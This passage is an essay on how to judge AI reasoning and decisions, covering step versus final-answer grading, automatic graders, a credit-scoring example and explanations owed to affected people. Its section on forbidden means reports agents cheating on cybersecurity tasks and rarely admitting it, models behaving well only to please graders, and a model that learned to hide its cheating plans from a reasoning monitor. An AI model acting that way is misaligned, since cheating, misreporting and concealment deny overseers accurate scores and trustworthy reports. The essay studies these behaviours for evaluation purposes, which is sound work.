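Developers have their own reason to look beyond final answers, because training makes a model do more of whatever they reward. If a model calculates 15% of 80 correctly despite a wrong step, grading only the answer rewards the mistake too, while grading each step would penalise it.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that grading a model's reasoning steps and grading only its final answers led to similar numbers of wrong answers on school maths problems. But models made fewer mistakes on the way to correct answers when developers graded the steps or used an automatic grader that imitated step grading.

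*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that step grading did better on harder problems. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one automatic grader on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps, and another only on whether final answers were correct. A model then wrote many solutions to each competition problem, and each grader picked the one it scored highest. The step grader picked a solution with the right answer on 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the other grader. These graders chose between finished solutions, so the result doesn't show what would happen if developers used them to train the model that writes the solutions.

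A small recent comparison tested this and found no benefit. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, once with an AI judge that gave partial credit for preliminary steps and once with a reward for correct final answers only. The model's accuracy was 31% with the judge and 34% with the final-answer reward. If they used 100 test problems, as in their main results, chance could easily explain the gap. The experiment is too small to count against step grading in general, but it is a reminder that a step grader helps only if it grades well.

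Amjith and colleagues then rewarded only the final answer and changed the training problems instead. Some began with a wrong first step, so the model had to recover from it to earn the reward. On test problems with a wrong first step, this model got 24% right, compared with 19% for a model trained on ordinary problems. Both models got 41% of normal problems right. The five-point gap could also be chance, but the idea is useful because it rewards recovering from mistakes without anyone having to mark the steps.

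Marking steps is expensive, so developers increasingly leave it to other programs. Advani trained a small classifier that flags flawed reasoning about 100 times faster than AI judges do. It caught 87% of the reasoning that the judges considered flawed, and the judges agreed with 88% of its flags. But its inputs include the number of steps and the length of the text, so it may be relying on shortcuts itself. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that when no program can mark work as right or wrong, developers can give an AI grader a rubric, a list of criteria for good answers.

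### Right results by forbidden means

AI agents take actions as well as answer questions, so they can also reach the right result by breaking the rules. Britain's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The US standards agency NIST describes a form of cheating called solution contamination, in which an agent solves a test task using information it wasn't supposed to have, like a student copying from the answer sheet.

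The AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions. Because the monitor may miss some cheating, the institute treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds. All five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and when asked about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Asking a model whether it behaved well therefore can't replace checking what it did.

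Cheating makes test scores misleading. Suppose an agent completes 90 out of 100 tasks but cheats on 50 of them, always successfully. On the 50 tasks it does honestly, it succeeds 40 times, or 80%. That is a better estimate than 90% of its success rate in a workplace where it can't cheat, but it may still be too high if the agent cheated on the hardest tasks.

A model may also behave well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, as the late version of o3 seemed to do. Højmark and colleagues tested for this by making the grader's wishes conflict with those of the model's developers or users. If they had only taught a model that its grader likes compact Python loops, and the model had started writing them, it might have been trying to please the grader, or it might have assumed that users would like them too. Højmark and colleagues think the method could also measure other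 traits that ordinary tests miss because models recognise that they are being tested. But the method requires permission to retrain copies of the model, which outside testers often don't have.

### Comparing the criteria

Different theories of justification support different kinds of check. Marchal and colleagues at Google combine several of these theories. They propose that people should trust AI agents that show competence, falsifiability (roughly, that others can find out when the agents are wrong) and intellectually virtuous behaviour. The table compares six more specific criteria.

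| Criterion | What it can detect | Which theory supports it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by type of case | Weaknesses that an average hides, such as sums with long carries | Process reliabilism | Enough checked examples of each type, and a good idea of which types matter |
| Calibration | Too much or too little confidence | Process reliabilism, extended to degrees of confidence | Many forecasts or answers with known outcomes |
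| Stability when irrelevant details change | Shortcuts, such as the comma | Dispositional accounts of basing, and versions of reliabilism that count other possible cases | Extra test runs, and a decision about which details are irrelevant |
| Faithfulness of stated reasons | Influences that the model leaves out, such as a hint | Theories of the basing relation, and internalism about users who rely on the reasons | Experiments that plant hints or alter the reasoning |
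| Evidence about mechanism | Ways the system could fail on questions nobody has tested | Virtue epistemology and causal accounts of basing | Access to the model and a lot of expert work, often with incomplete results |
| A chance to contest | Wrong data about a person, or circumstances the system ignored | None directly, though any theory can count the mistakes it uncovers as evidence | Staff to review complaints, and some disclosure |

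The comma model would pass the first two checks on the original quizzes. It would fail the stability check, but only if a tester removed the comma, either because of evidence about the model's mechanism or on a good guess.

The chance to contest a decision is a right, but it can also reveal mistakes that a company's own figures can't. Suppose a credit scorer accepts 9,000 applicants and rejects 1,000, and 95% of those it accepts pay their bills. The company knows it was right about 8,550 people and wrong about 450. It doesn't know how many of the 1,000 it rejected would have paid, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%. It could narrow this range by giving contracts to some rejected applicants at random. Successful complaints also reveal some wrong rejections, although the people who complain aren't a random sample.

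### The case against process criteria

A model can produce plausible reasons on demand. Advani thinks that when small models are told to check their work, they write text that looks like reflection without reflecting. Rewarding good reasons can make this worse. Baker and colleagues found that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it could learn to stop mentioning them and keep cheating. A regulator who demands plausible reasons may likewise get them without any change in the decisions.

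This is a serious objection to judging reasons by how convincing they sound, but a much weaker one to testing whether the stated reasons affected the result. If a company tells CK that two more years at her address would have changed the result, a regulator can rerun the assessment with only that change. If the result stays the same, the explanation fails the test, however convincing it sounds.

Explanations can also make people trust an AI more without making their answers more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a user follows 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and chooses the opposite answer on the rest, getting 80 correct. With explanations,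 the user follows 78 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. The user now follows the AI 96 times instead of 80, but still gets 80 correct.

Explanations shouldn't get credit just because users like them or follow the AI more often. They improve accuracy only if they help users tell right answers from wrong ones. A note that an applicant's address is missing might do that, while a fluent paragraph about her "overall risk profile" probably wouldn't. The explanation CK asked for has a different purpose, which is to help her contest the score rather than trust it.

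A harder objection is that insisting on a readable method may rule out a more accurate one. If a readable system for diagnosing a disease is right 90% of the time and an opaque one 95%, using the readable one on 10,000 patients means 500 more wrong diagnoses, which would be hard to justify to the patients affected. Step grading carries a similar risk, because a grader may mark down a correct step that people don't recognise and so steer a model away from a better method than theirs.

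Readable methods aren't always less accurate. Dubova and colleagues, for example, reported little evidence that complex models predict reoffending better than simple ones. Most of the criteria in the table don't require a readable method. Testers can measure an opaque system's accuracy by type of case, its calibration and its stability without understanding how it works. The Court of Justice didn't require Dun & Bradstreet to publish its algorithm or use a simpler one. Where a readable method is less accurate, that is a good reason not to require one, but it isn't a reason to drop the other checks.

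### Reasons owed to a person

Reasons to believe an answer differ from reasons owed to a person, and much of the dispute comes from confusing the two. An engineer who uses an AI to forecast the wind needs evidence that the forecasts are reliable, but a forecast isn't a decision about a person, so no one is owed an explanation. CK was owed one whether or not her score was right, because the decision affected her and she had a right to contest it. Smart and colleagues made a similar point about prisoners' risk scores.

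Improving one kind of reason doesn't necessarily improve the other. Raising a scorer's accuracy from 95% to 99% gives the phone company a better reason to believe its scores, but CK still doesn't know why she was refused. Explaining the scores more clearly helps CK, but it gives the phone company more reason to believe them only if the explanation shows something about how they succeed or fail. A refusal to explain is only weak evidence that a score is wrong, since the company may be protecting an accurate method from competitors.

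If CK learns that her score depended on an address she left years ago, she has a reason to contest the score and the phone company has a reason to stop believing it. CK can rely on a judge to examine the formula privately and confirm that the company's explanation is true. But she still needs to know which facts counted against her, because she may be the only person who can tell that they are wrong.
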